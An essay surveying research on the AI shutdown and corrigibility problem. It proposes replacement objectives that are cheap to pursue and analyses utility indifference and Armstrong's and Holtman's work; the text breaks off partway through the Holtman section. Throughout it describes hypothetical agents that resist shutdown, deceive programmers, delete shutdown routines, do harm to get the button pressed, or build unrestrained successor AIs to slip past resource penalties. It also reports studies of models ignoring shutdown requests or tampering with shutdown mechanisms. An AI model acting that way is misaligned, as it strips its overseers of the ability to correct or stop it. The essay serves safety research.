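# Choosing replacement objectives for AI agents that are cheap to pursue

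## Why it is hard to change an agent's objective

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. The people who run it may later want it to pursue a different objective or stop work altogether, and several proposals in AI safety would let them order that change by, for example, pressing a button. This only works if the agent leaves the button working. One way to ensure that is to make the agent value the second objective before anyone orders the change, but the agent will then also prepare for that objective, using resources that people meant for the original job. The proposal examined here is to choose a second objective that is cheap to pursue, meaning that a small, fixed amount of resources achieves it almost as well as unlimited resources would. No single paper seems to set out this proposal under an agreed definition, but parts of it appear in work on the shutdown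 problem, which is the problem of building a useful agent that does not resist being turned off.

### Expected utility

Most of that work models the agent as an expected utility maximiser. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. To evaluate an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action leads to it and adds up the results. It takes the action with the highest total.

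The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it means staying dry but encumbered, which has utility 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has utility 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. This is less than 5, so the walker should take the umbrella.

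The sizes of the utilities matter here as well as their order. If the encumbered walk drops to 4, the soaking rises to 2 and the free, dry walk falls to 8, the ranking of outcomes stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. However, multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to all of them, never changes which action is best. A utility function taken alone therefore has no natural zero or unit, which causes trouble when someone tries to combine two of them.

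Words like "prefers" and "wants" are shorthand here. Thornley (2024) notes in *The shutdown problem* that readers who object to them can substitute "acts like it wants". The arguments below still hold with that substitution.

### The reason to resist

An expected utility maximiser evaluates every option with its current utility function, including the option of letting someone replace that function. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess-playing robot that would resist having its utility function altered to include checkers, because it would then play less chess. Suppose the robot expects to play 1,000 games of chess if left alone and 500 after the alteration, and that blocking the alteration would take the time of 10 games. It would block the alteration, because it would then expect to play 990 games rather than 500. It needs no survival instinct or attachment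 to its own character to reach this decision. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, expected the same reasoning to lead almost all advanced systems to protect their utility functions. Among the exceptions, a system that has become very poor might accept payment to change its goals.

Telling an agent that its programmers meant to give it a different objective does not help. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that the agent still evaluates the correction by the objective it has. It may then have a reason to deceive the programmers about what that objective is.

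Adding a shutdown routine to the code doesn't help either if the objective stays the same. An agent that is still looking for ways to make paperclips, and that understands its own program, will find that the routine lowers the expected number of paperclips. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that such an agent would delete the routine if it could edit its code. Soares and colleagues think penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button have a similar weakness, because the agent still gains by misleading people and so has an incentive to search for methods that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. The researchers would prefer a system that never runs that search.

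This reasoning applies only to agents that can foresee the change and act to prevent it. Thornley contrasts such agents with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which can neither foresee being shut down nor prevent it.

One philosophical objection to this argument comes from Southan, Ward and Semler, who argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. In their view, rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and an agent that drops a goal does not violate this requirement because it no longer has the goal. They may well be right about rationality, but this is little reassurance about a maximiser of the kind just described. Such an agent compares whole futures by its present utility function, and a future in which it pursues something else scores badly whether or not rationality requires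 it to preserve its goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises a different objection: self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals and still conflict with others, such as respect for what people want, so nobody can infer that the agent will resist without knowing all its goals and their weights. He compares the agent to his dog, which wants to eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when told to, because its preference is conditional on the request. This seems a fair warning against treating resistance as a settled prediction about real systems. But an agent with such a conditional preference might still try to prevent the request from being made, and most of the difficulty turns out to come from that possibility.

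In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models shutdown requests in the middle of software tasks. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of responses on three sets of tasks, and the highest rate for any one model on any set was 11.7%. The tests cover how a model responds to a shutdown request, not whether it would act earlier to prevent one. However, the paper cites a separate experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

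### The button model

Soares and colleagues reduced the problem to three steps:

1. The agent takes a first action, a1.
2. People press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, o, which reveals which of the two happened.
3. The agent takes a second action, a2.

The agent's first action can change the probability that people press the button. The agent might do honest work, cut the button's wires, or lie to the programmers. It has a single utility function, U(a1, o, a2), over the whole sequence of first action, observation and second action. It plans backwards. For each first action and observation, it finds the second action with the highest utility. It then chooses the first action with the highest expected utility, assuming it will take the best second action afterwards.

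The programmers start with two separate functions. U_N, the original objective, is their first attempt at writing down what they want done, and they do not fully trust it. U_S, the replacement objective, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine U_N and U_S into one function U that meets five requirements:

1. If people press the button, the agent shuts down.
2. The agent has no incentive to stop people from pressing it.
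3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. The agent has an incentive to build other agents, or new versions of itself, only if these also obey shutdown commands.
5. In every other respect, the agent pursues U_N.

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it or shut it down. They treat the shutdown button as a simplified version of that larger problem and do not expect anyone to install a literal button. They also concede that it is unrealistic to assume U_S, the utility function for shutting down, is already available, because it is hard to specify what counts as a safe shutdown.

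Thornley's version of the shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when people press a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Arbital's "switch problem" is the more general problem of making an agent switch between any two utility functions at the press of a button. The general version is more useful here because it leaves the second utility function open.

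### Why the simplest rule fails

The obvious way to combine the two functions is to use U_N in every case where the button stays unpressed and U_S in every case where people press it:

U = U_N if the button stays unpressed
U = U_S if people press the button

This rule solves part of the problem. Once people press the button, the agent maximises only U_S, so it shuts down. It also no longer has the paperclip-maker's reason to delete its shutdown routine, because shutting down on command is part of what it maximises.

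The problem arises earlier, at a1. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 0.6 under U_N if the button stays unpressed, and let p be the probability that people press it. If shutting down is worth 1 under U_S, the agent's expected utility is 0.6(1 − p) + 1 × p, or 0.6 + 0.4p. This increases with p, so the agent does best by pressing the button itself. If shutting down is worth only 0.2, the expected utility is 0.6 − 0.4p, and the agent does best by making sure that nobody can press the button. The expected utility is independent of p only if shutting down is worth exactly 0.6.

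Utility functions have no fixed zero or unit, which matters when U_S is combined with U_N. Within U_S, assigning 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else expresses the same preference as assigning 0.2 and 0. Either version alone would make the agent shut down. Once combined with U_N, however, the first makes the agent seek its own shutdown, while the second makes it resist.

The same point applies beyond buttons, and *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates it with casino bets. A gambler with an even chance of winning $100 or $10 expects $55. The gambler should accept a cut in the top prize to $90 if the chance of winning it rises to three in four, because the expected winnings are then $70. If both prizes are $100, the gambler has no reason to make such a trade. Cutting one prize by $10 in exchange for a three-in-four chance of the other would lower the expected winnings from $100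 to $97.50.

The agent in the button model behaves like the gambler who is willing to pay. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will accept a loss on U_N to make a press less likely if the payoff for shutdown is low enough, and to make a press more likely if that payoff is high enough. In an invented example, the chance of a press is 0.5 if the agent leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it interferes to block a press, and 0.9 if it interferes to cause one. Either kind of interference lowers the value of U_N that the agent can achieve from 0.6 to 0.5.

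| Payoff of U_S for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Block a press | Cause a press | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.95 | Cause |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.59 | Leave alone |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.23 | Block |

With these numbers, the agent leaves the button alone for any payoff between 0.375 and 0.625, so the payoff doesn't have to be exact. This tolerance exists only because the agent loses 0.1 by interfering. If it lost 0.01, the safe range would shrink to between about 0.578 and 0.603, and if it lost nothing, only a payoff of 0.6 would work. Soares and colleagues note the same pattern, which is worrying because a more capable agent will presumably lose less by interfering.

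An agent that seeks its own shutdown may be dangerous if it cannot reach the shutdown button. People press the button when an agent behaves alarmingly, so an agent that assigns high enough utility to shutdown has a reason to behave that way. Soares and colleagues warn that it might deliberately do harm to make people press the button.

Thornley's theorems suggest that the difficulty extends beyond this one model. They cover a wider class of agents than expected utility maximisers, and under conditions that look innocuous they link preferring a particular state of the button to trying to bring it about. He also finds that patience makes the problem worse, because an agent that gives more weight to later outcomes will sacrifice more now to control the button later.

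In the three-step model, the programmers can set the payoff for shutdown equal to what U_N offers. Soares and colleagues' formula sets it to the highest value of U_N that any pair of actions could achieve with the button unpressed. Outside the model, nobody knows that value when writing the utility function, and it changes over time. If the programmers guess right and fix the payoff at 0.6, good news could still raise the agent's expectation from U_N to 0.9, giving it a reason to block the button, or bad news could lower the expectation to 0.3, giving it a reason to press the button. The best-known response is utility indifference, a design that keeps adjusting the payoff so that the agent neither gains nor loses by the switch, but it has problems of its own.

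### What people can still choose

So far U_S has been a single payoff for a single final act, and only its size had to be chosen. Its content matters too, because the agent's first action can affect how well it will do on U_S later. A shutdown that requires machinery to come safely to rest goes better if the agent wrote the machinery's software with that in mind, but writing it that way takes time away from pursuing U_N. This puts the fourth requirement in tension with the fifth. Soares and colleagues ask how much an agent should sacrifice to keep its shutdown behaviour intact, and leave the question open. They add that the answer cannot be "at all costs", because the agent might then spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

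How much an agent gains by setting aside resources before a switch depends on U_S, its objective after the switch. If U_S rewarded making as many staples as possible, every ton of steel the agent had saved would help, whereas a modest shutdown might need very little saved. The people who install the switch may have some freedom to choose U_S, so the question is which choice makes a safe switch easier.

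## What makes an objective cheap to pursue

The people who install a switch need to know which replacement objectives require only a small reserve. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* comes close to the proposal but doesn't define cheapness. It suggests finding a utility function that makes an agent harmlessly switch itself off, then pairing it with a safe switch. It also warns that the utility function could go wrong: the agent might build a helper that takes over all the matter in the universe to guard against the remote chance of being turned back on. That agent does shut down, but it uses enormous resources to stay off, so shutdown is not automatically a cheap objective.

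*Task goal* comes closer to a definition, describing a "Task" as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded part of space, in a limited time and with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible doesn't qualify, because it covers every paperclip anywhere, now or in the future. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) look for much the same property. They want a goal that is "intrinsically easy to reach" because, they argue, an agent with such a goal doesn't need dangerous sub-goals. Their agent would not switch objectives, however. Shutdown would be its only final goal from the start, and people would withhold shutdown until the agent had done useful work.

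### A definition with numbers

A more exact version, reconstructed from these descriptions, goes as follows. Let r be the amount of resources that an agent can spend on the replacement objective, and let V(r) be the highest expected value of U_S that it can reach with them. The agent can always leave resources unused, so V(r) never falls as r grows. Write V(∞) for the level it approaches. U_S is cheap if there is a small amount r0 for which

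V(∞) − V(r0) ≤ ε × [V(∞) − V(0)]

where ε is a small fraction such as 0.01. With that value, r0 buys at least 99% of the improvement that unlimited resources would buy. The margin has to be a share of the total because utility functions have no fixed unit, so a gap of 0.01 means nothing by itself.

Suppose a successful shutdown is worth 1 and a failed one 0. With no resources the shutdown is certain to fail, and each unit of resources halves the chance of failure, so V(r) = 1 − 1/2^r. Seven units bring V to about 0.992, so r0 is 7 for a margin of 1%. If the chance of failure fell more slowly, as 1/(r + 1), the same margin would take 99 units. Whether 7 or 99 units counts as small depends on how many the agent controls and what else it could do with them.

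The definition simplifies by treating resources as a single quantity. An objective might need almost no steel but a great deal of influence over people, for example if it requires that nobody ever restart the agent. Running the test separately for each resource that matters would be safer. The result also depends on the setting. An agent that answers letters can stop at once, while an agent halfway through a chemical process needs time and equipment to stop safely, so the same U_S can require few resources for one and many for the other.

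### Six candidates

| Replacement objective | What nearly full success takes | What might still reward more spending |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | One command, or an orderly halt of the machinery the agent runs | Extra assurance that the shutdown works and lasts |
| Suspend to disk | A halt, plus storage for the saved state | Extra copies and protection for the files |
| Do nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
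| Make one cup of coffee | Water, coffee and a few minutes | Spare cups, and checks on the first one |
| Make 100 paperclips | A few metres of wire | Spare paperclips and recounts |
| Make as many staples as possible | Nearly all the metal within reach | Every further staple |

At a margin of 1%, the first five objectives take few resources to pursue in ordinary settings. Staple-making takes many, even though V has a limit if the agent can reach only a finite amount of metal. If every ton yields the same number of staples, getting 99% of the score takes 99% of the metal. So r0 has to be small, and it isn't enough for V to level off somewhere.

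An objective can be cheap to pursue and still be useless. "Do nothing" scores best, and one way to write it down is to give every outcome the same utility, which makes V flat and r0 zero. Arbital rejects this as a shutdown objective because a maximiser that values every outcome equally has no defined action. Its internal processes might carry on and produce coherent, harmful behaviour. A usable U_S has to single out harmless behaviour, and Arbital adds that it should make a generally intelligent agent switch itself off even if every other outcome were open to it.

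Suspending to disk is a more demanding version of shutdown. Arbital describes an agent that would safely abandon all its earlier plans and save itself with its log files intact, and suggests that the utility function for this would be harder to find than one for simple shutdown. Saving the files takes little effort, but keeping them safe might take a lot. Goldstein and Robinson point out that an agent expecting only a temporary shutdown may first set up cyber defences so that people cannot disable it permanently while it is off. The incentive is stronger if the agent has another goal to return to, such as making paperclips. This suggests that U_S should reward the agent for writing the file and not depend on whether the file later survives.

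People also need to settle U_S in advance. *Resource gathering and precorriged agents* describes an agent that has an equal chance of being told to create paperclips or destroy them, depending on a distant event it cannot affect. Making a paperclip now gains the agent nothing, because the expected benefit and loss cancel, but it still gathers resources because they will be useful either way. If r units allow it to create or destroy r paperclips, V(r) is r/2 + r/2 = r, so the undecided objective is as open-ended as staple-making. Even a small chance that the replacement is open-ended gives the agent some use for every extra ton of steel, although how much it saves depends on the weights.

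### Side effects, specification and the cost to developers

An objective that takes little effort to pursue can still do a lot of damage. Flooding a workshop might take one turn of a valve, whereas putting every object in it back exactly where it was last year might take months and would have little effect on the rest of the world. Minimising side effects can even be an open-ended task. In *Mild optimization*'s example, an agent that must paint one car pink while changing as little else as possible would try as hard as it could to push its other effects towards zero.

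Goldstein and Robinson treat how few resources an objective takes to pursue separately from how easy it is to specify. They argue that goals tied closely to human values are hard both to specify and to reach, while shutdown is easy on both counts. They suggest defining shutdown as computing use below some threshold. But an objective can have one property without the other. Staple-making is easy to specify but has no small r0, while a safe shutdown may need few resources and still be hard to specify.

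*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, calls a preference cheap if developers would have to spend little to satisfy it. The post considers AI systems that acquire preferences nobody intended, such as a desire for a high score from whatever grades their work, which developers can provide for almost nothing. It argues that developers should give the system high scores as long as they don't catch it undermining their control, provided this doesn't make the system much less useful or more ambitious. The reason is that a system that already has what it wants gains less by taking control.

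To find the right payment, developers would offer the system choices between a guaranteed payment and a gamble, which might give a 99% chance of the inexpensive thing it wants most and a neutral outcome otherwise. They would adjust the payment until the system is roughly indifferent between the two. If the neutral outcome is worth 0 to the system and the best inexpensive thing is worth 1, the payment is worth 0.99. The system then gains by seizing control only if its chance of success is higher than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep paying. If that confidence is 0.9, the threshold is about 0.89.

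The scheme has large gaps, most of which the post acknowledges. A system might conceal what it wants or disbelieve the offer. It might also have ambitious preferences that no small offer would satisfy, and removing its modest preferences could then leave the ambitious ones to direct its behavior. According to the post, the method probably would not contain systems vastly more powerful than humanity. The reported trial consisted of only two conversations, in which Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus generally denied having preferences.

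An objective can be harmful to developers but take the agent few resources to pursue, or the reverse. Redwood lists a motivation to disable monitoring systems among those that are hard to satisfy, because acting on it harms the developers, but the agent might need only one command to do it. Developers can grant a high score with almost no effort, but an agent left to secure the score for itself could use unlimited resources to make sure nobody ever revised it. When switching an agent to a new objective, the agent's own resource use matters more than the burden on developers, because it determines how much the agent has reason to set aside before the switch.

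### Bounded utility and unbounded effort

A utility function is bounded if its values stay between some floor and some ceiling. A bounded objective can still take vast resources to pursue, because utility may approach the ceiling very slowly. For example, if making s staples has a utility of s/(s + 1 trillion), the utility never exceeds 1, but reaching 0.99 takes 99 trillion staples.

An agent may also keep working on an objective after it has almost reached the maximum utility. *Task goal* illustrates this with Disney's story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and the broomstick floods the workshop. Suppose the broomstick gets a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full by one o'clock and 0 if it isn't, with nothing extra for overfilling it. The broomstick maximises expected utility, and it can never be certain that the cauldron is full,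 because its cameras or memory might be faulty. Each extra bucket of water very slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full, so pouring it has a higher expected utility than stopping.

*Mild optimization* gives the example of an agent whose goal is to produce at least one pink car. The agent ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above a plan with a 0.999 chance. If using a little more energy always raises the probability slightly, the best plan uses all the available energy.

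Goldstein and Robinson call this behaviour entrenchment and trace it to three assumptions. The agent maximises expected utility, it never assigns zero probability to anything possible, and its utility depends only on whether it has at least reached the goal. An agent told to make at least a thousand paperclips may make a million, be 99.999% confident that it has succeeded, and still have a reason to continue. Asking for exactly a thousand removes the reason to make spares, but the agent might count and recount the ones it has. They think a deadline may help, unless the agent is unsure what time it is.

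Goldstein and Robinson expect shutdown to be mostly free of this problem. An agent that has shut down can't take further precautions, and an agent that is still thinking can be certain that it hasn't shut down yet. These are good points about what happens after a successful shutdown, but they are less reassuring about a switch, where much of the concern is with the resources an agent uses beforehand. Goldstein and Robinson accept that any entrenchment would have to come before the successful attempt. They argue that an agent that tried to disempower people first would risk being stopped, so it would do better to just try shutting down. That depends on how easily people could stop it. Their argument also leaves out quieter preparations, such as fitting a hundred spare off-switches, which nobody would have much reason to block.

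In the earlier shutdown example, each unit of resources halves the chance of failure, so the eighth unit adds 1/256 to the chance of success, the ninth adds 1/512 and the fiftieth adds less than a trillionth. U_S is cheap by the definition above, with r0 equal to 7, but an agent that only maximises the probability of being off will keep using resources until it has none left, because each unit raises that probability and using it has no downside for the agent.

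Now suppose U_S also subtracts 0.001 for every unit the agent spends:

| Units bought | Chance that shutdown fails | Gain from the last unit, before the charge | Expected utility after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.49900 |
| 7 | 1/128 | 0.00781 | 0.98519 |
| 8 | 1/256 | 0.00391 | 0.98809 |
| 9 | 1/512 | 0.00195 | 0.98905 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.00098 | 0.98902 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 0.00000095 | 0.98000 |

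The agent buys nine units and accepts a 1 in 512 chance of failure. A tenth unit would add 1/1,024 to the chance of success, which is slightly less than its price of 0.001.

So a small r0 shows that a small reserve would be enough, but the agent also needs a reason to stop there. "Shut down" does not supply that reason unless people add a cost or a cut-off. (Before the switch, U_N competes for the same resources and therefore acts as a price too, but this competition ends once the agent cares only about U_S.)

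### Choosing between a cost and a cut-off

A satisficing agent accepts any plan whose expected utility meets a cut-off, rather than looking for the best plan. *Task goal* tentatively accepts the instruction to carry out a policy that has at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron at least 90% full. A reader commenting on Arbital's page proposes a similar objective for shutdown, which is met when the agent has a greater than 99.999% chance of performing a defined action that switches off the power. In the halving example, meeting a cut-off of 99% takes 7 units and meeting one of 99.999% takes 17.

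The two methods behave differently when shutdown turns out to be harder than people expected. Suppose each unit removes only a tenth of the remaining chance of failure. An agent with a 99.999% cut-off then needs 110 units. If some fault keeps the chance of success below 99.9% whatever the agent does, it can't reach the cut-off, and the cut-off alone doesn't determine what it should do instead. An agent penalized 0.001 per unit would use 44 units and accept a failure rate of about 1%. It would never use more than 1,000 units on any version of the problem, because success is worth only 1.

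The price doesn't have to be exact if the gains from further precautions shrink quickly. In the halving example, if the price is cut from 0.001 to 0.000001, the agent buys 19 units instead of 9. But if the chance of failure falls as 1/(r + 1), the same cut leads it to buy 999 units instead of 31. People who set the price would therefore want to know roughly how quickly further precautions lose their value.

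A cut-off lets the agent stop but gives it no reason to. *Mild optimization* notes that a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes a threshold of 0.95, so extreme plans remain acceptable and the broomstick may still flood the workshop. The agent might also replace itself with a maximiser, since this would probably pass too. The page calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because the agent approves of its present way of choosing but also of other ways.

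An agent could drift towards maximising without making any drastic decision. Many steps in a computation involve choosing among several good options, and picking the best is often as easy to program as picking any of them. *Thinking about maximization and corrigibility* gives the example of an AI that chooses moderately from plans that look reasonable to people. Its job is to build a monitor that recognises code for training large language models. It may need a component that understands code well, and it may produce that component by running a machine-learning process that maximises something, in which case its moderately chosen plan would still contain a maximiser.

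If a penalty is part of U_S, the agent's usual reason to resist changes to its utility function helps people, because it leads the agent to keep the penalty and build it into any successor. A satisficing rule lacks this protection because it governs how the agent chooses and is not something the agent values. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* makes the related point that an agent can maximise expected utility and still settle for a plan it found with little searching, if the computation needed to find a better one uses up something it is trying to save.

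The hard part is measuring the agent's use of resources correctly, since the agent saves only the resources that the penalty counts. If the penalty covers electricity alone, the agent may use people's time freely. *Mild optimization* describes a worse loophole, in which the agent builds a second AI that optimises without restraint, because building it takes the agent little effort. According to the page, the second AI's optimising should count against the first, but the page offers no way to measure it and treats the problem as open. A higher penalty would give the agent more reason to use such loopholes.

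One partial alternative is a quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the top 1% of outcomes instead of seeking the best one. *Mild optimization* favors it because, unlike a satisficer, it would not as readily turn itself into a maximiser as stay as it is. A quantilizer tends to fall short on goals that are very improbable in the normal course of events. That may matter less for shutdown than for more ambitious goals, since machines ordinarily power off.

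A penalty on resource use is also easier to enforce when U_S requires very little. If the agent only has to run one command within a minute, people can list nearly everything it might need and treat any other resource use as a fault. If it has to wind down a factory first, the list is much longer, and it would be harder to tell whether building a second AI to help was a legitimate use of resources.

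## Why an indifferent agent does not prepare for the change

Even when a replacement objective takes few resources to pursue, an agent will set them aside only if it gives that objective some weight before the switch. Under utility indifference, the best-known design for a safe switch, the agent gives it no weight.

### The correction term

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, proposed the first version in a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Arbital calls it the first technical proposal for solving any part of the corrigibility problem. The utility function sets the payoff for shutdown to match the value available under U_N, so the programmers no longer have to guess it.

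In the three-step button model, let v_N(a1) be the value of U_N that the agent can expect after its first action if the button stays unpressed. Let v_S(a1) be the value of U_S that it can expect if people press the button. The version that Soares and colleagues analyse is:

U = U_N if the button stays unpressed
U = U_S + f(a1) if people press the button
f(a1) = v_N(a1) − v_S(a1)

The first half of the correction term f makes up for the U_N the agent loses when people press the button, so it has no reason to stop them. The second half subtracts what the agent expects to gain from U_S, so it has no reason to make them press the button. In the earlier example, the agent expected 0.6 from U_N. If shutdown is worth 1, f is −0.4, and if shutdown is worth 0.2, f is 0.4. The agent gets 0.6 in every case.

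The agent still shuts down on command. The correction depends only on the first action, so it is already fixed when people press the button, and the agent then picks the second action that scores highest on U_S.

Now let p be the probability of a press after a1. The expected utility of a1 is

(1 − p) × v_N(a1) + p × [v_S(a1) + v_N(a1) − v_S(a1)] = v_N(a1)

The probability p has dropped out, as the programmers wanted, but so has v_S. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it believed that nobody was going to press the button. The agent does this even if it knows that a press is coming.

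### Bob's walk across London

Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he gets there. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If she presses it, a device calculates how long Bob would take to reach each place from where he is, and adjusts his pay to cover the difference. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, it adds £10. He expects the same money whether or not Alice presses the button, so he has no reason to take the button from her or press it himself.

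Suppose Bob could take a slightly slower street that keeps him closer to both places. These are his prospects on each route with 50 minutes left before midnight:

| | Direct route | Middle route |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to Tower Bridge | 10 | 11 |
| Minutes to St Paul's | 28 | 21 |
| Pay if Alice does not press | £40 | £39 |
| Pay at St Paul's before the adjustment | £22 | £29 |
| Adjustment | £18 | £10 |
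| Pay if Alice presses now | £40 | £39 |

If Alice presses, the middle route gets him to St Paul's seven minutes sooner, but it also reduces the adjustment by more than he gains. He ends up £1 worse off on that route whether or not she presses, so he takes the direct one even if he is certain that she will. Without the adjustment, he would take the middle route if he thought the chance of a press was above one in eight.

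### Successors and the shutdown mechanism

Bob's stubbornness wastes a few minutes. The same attitude is more worrying in Soares and colleagues' example of an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery, because the agent may leave out the routine for a safe stop. Suppose that leaving the routine out gives 0.6 on U_N if the button stays unpressed and 0 on U_S if people press it, while including it gives 0.599 and 1. The correction is then 0.6 without the routine and −0.401 with it. After a press, the agent's total is 0.6 without the routine and 0.599 with it, so the agent leaves it out.

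A larger penalty in U_S would not help. If runaway machinery scored −1,000,000, the correction would rise to 1,000,000.6 and the total would still be 0.6. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent takes the option that scores higher on U_N, no matter how small the gain or how large the loss on U_S.

The same reasoning applies to the agent's own code. An indifferent agent does not object to its shutdown routine, but it would delete the routine to free a little memory. Arbital traces this to an objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who noticed that the correction puts a minus sign in front of U_S. Anything that worsens the agent's prospects under U_S therefore increases its compensation. If the agent does not count these future increases, it will instead disapprove of later versions of itself that recalculate the compensation.

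Soares and colleagues say that another version by Armstrong avoids the failure with successors but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and so take bad gambles. They think the failure will be hard to fix because compensation is central to the technique. The failure also follows from asking for an agent that behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser until people press the button, since a real U_N-maximiser would also leave out the stopping routine. The agent can prepare for another objective only if it is allowed to depart somewhat from U_N.

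### Managing the news

The other half of the correction causes a separate problem because v_N averages only the cases in which the button stays unpressed. The agent can therefore raise v_N by arranging for the button to be pressed in the bad cases.

In Soares and colleagues' example, U_N is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin has a v_N of 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. This raises v_N to 10, so the agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, and the agent then shuts itself down, but the correction gives it the 10 it would have had from heads.

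Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. The phrase comes from the philosopher David Lewis's criticism of evidential decision theory, which judges an action partly by what it would be evidence for. An agent that can't reach its button might again do harm to get it pressed, this time whenever it gets disappointing news. If people tend to press the button after news that U_N counts as very good, the agent also has a reason to change those people so that they don't.

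Giving U_S a fixed weight does not solve this problem by itself. Arbital describes an agent that gives the case where the button is pressed a weight of 0.25, regardless of the real probability of a press. The agent could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and then act as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

Soares and colleagues suspect that a different way of reasoning about the button could remove the problem, and some later utility functions avoid it. Bob's device also avoids it, because it starts from where he actually is when Alice presses the button. If a closed road has just added 15 minutes to his walk to the bridge, her pressing the button won't recover that time. But Bob still refuses the middle route, so an agent that stops managing the news can remain just as unprepared for the change.

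### Armstrong's argument for caring from the start

Armstrong later argued in *Corrigibility thoughts I* that the agent has to care about the later objective from the beginning. In his example, an agent maximises paperclips, and its operators may change it into a staple maximiser. It can invest in two companies, General Paperclips and Staples United.

Under option A, the agent buys shares in General Paperclips and can never sell them. Under option B, it keeps the right to exchange them later for shares in Staples United. Option C gives it slightly more of General Paperclips but destroys Staples United and most of the rest of the world. Option D does nearly the same damage and leaves some choices open.

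The first two columns of numbers below are Armstrong's, and "or" marks a choice the agent has kept open. The last two columns, added here, give each option's score, which is (1 − q) times the best U_N it allows plus q times the best U_S it allows, where q is the weight on staples.

| Option | U_N (paperclips) | U_S (staples) | Score if q = 0 | Score if q = 0.000002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99.9998 |
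| B | 100 or 0 | 0 or 100 | 100 | 100 |
| C | 101 | −1,000,000 | 101 | 98.9998 |
| D | 101 or 0 | −1,000,000 or −999,000 | 101 | 99.0018 |

An indifferent agent acts as if q were 0, so it picks C or D even if its operators are almost certain to switch it to staples. An agent that took q into account would prefer B to C once q exceeded 1 in 1,000,101, and B to D once q exceeded 1 in 999,101. Giving the switch a weight just above one in a million would therefore be enough to rule out both disasters.

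Armstrong includes D to answer the suggestion that an agent could value flexibility without caring about staples at all. D allows the widest range of outcomes, but all its staple outcomes are terrible. He adds that caring a little about U_S can also mean having a small probability of caring about it a lot.

The one-in-a-million figure is not very reassuring. It is low because C does a million units of damage to gain one extra unit of U_N. A weight that stops the agent from burning down the world may be far too small to make it take ordinary precautions. The stopping routine in the machinery example lowers U_N by 0.001 and raises U_S by 1, so the agent would need a weight of about one in a thousand to include it. The figure also depends on the scale of U_S, which is arbitrary. Dividing every staple number by 1,000 raises the threshold to about one in a thousand.

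### Can the agent care only about successors?

Armstrong's argument depends on it being impossible to make an agent ignore U_S except when it builds a successor, the case that Soares and colleagues' fourth requirement concerns. He points out that option A could equally be a decision to give the money to a subagent that only ever maximises paperclips, and option B a decision to give it to one that people can switch to staples. In most toy models, he says, any set of options can be rewritten as a choice of subagents, and vice versa.

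This equivalence is less exact outside toy models. Shares that nobody can sell sit in an account, whereas a paperclip-maximising subagent can go on trading and may resist anyone who tries to stop it. The subagent could easily be worse for the staple maximiser.

But the argument can survive with the weaker premise that the agent can do similar damage without building a successor. Option C is an example, since destroying Staples United takes no successor. An irrevocable contract might also do such damage. So even if successors are a distinct kind of thing, Armstrong seems right that a concern confined to them would leave serious gaps.

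His conclusion also applies only if designers want to be sure that giving the agent extra options never makes the expected results worse. They might instead try to keep the worst options out of its reach, though this gets harder as the agent becomes more capable. Armstrong warns that the boundaries of the model are very unclear. He also concludes that the agent must care at least a bit about every objective it might later receive. That list would be long if the operators could choose any objective, but settling on one U_S in advance reduces it to one.

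### Holtman's car factory

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) claims to satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements while keeping a correction term. Its simulated agent runs a factory that makes ten cars in each time step. Under U_N, a petrol car is worth 2 points and an electric car 1. At the end of the sixth step, people press a button to stop petrol production, and from then on U_S applies, under which a petrol car is worth −2 points and an electric car 1. The agent can also make nine petrol cars in a step and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. It knows exactly how its small world works and plans perfectly.

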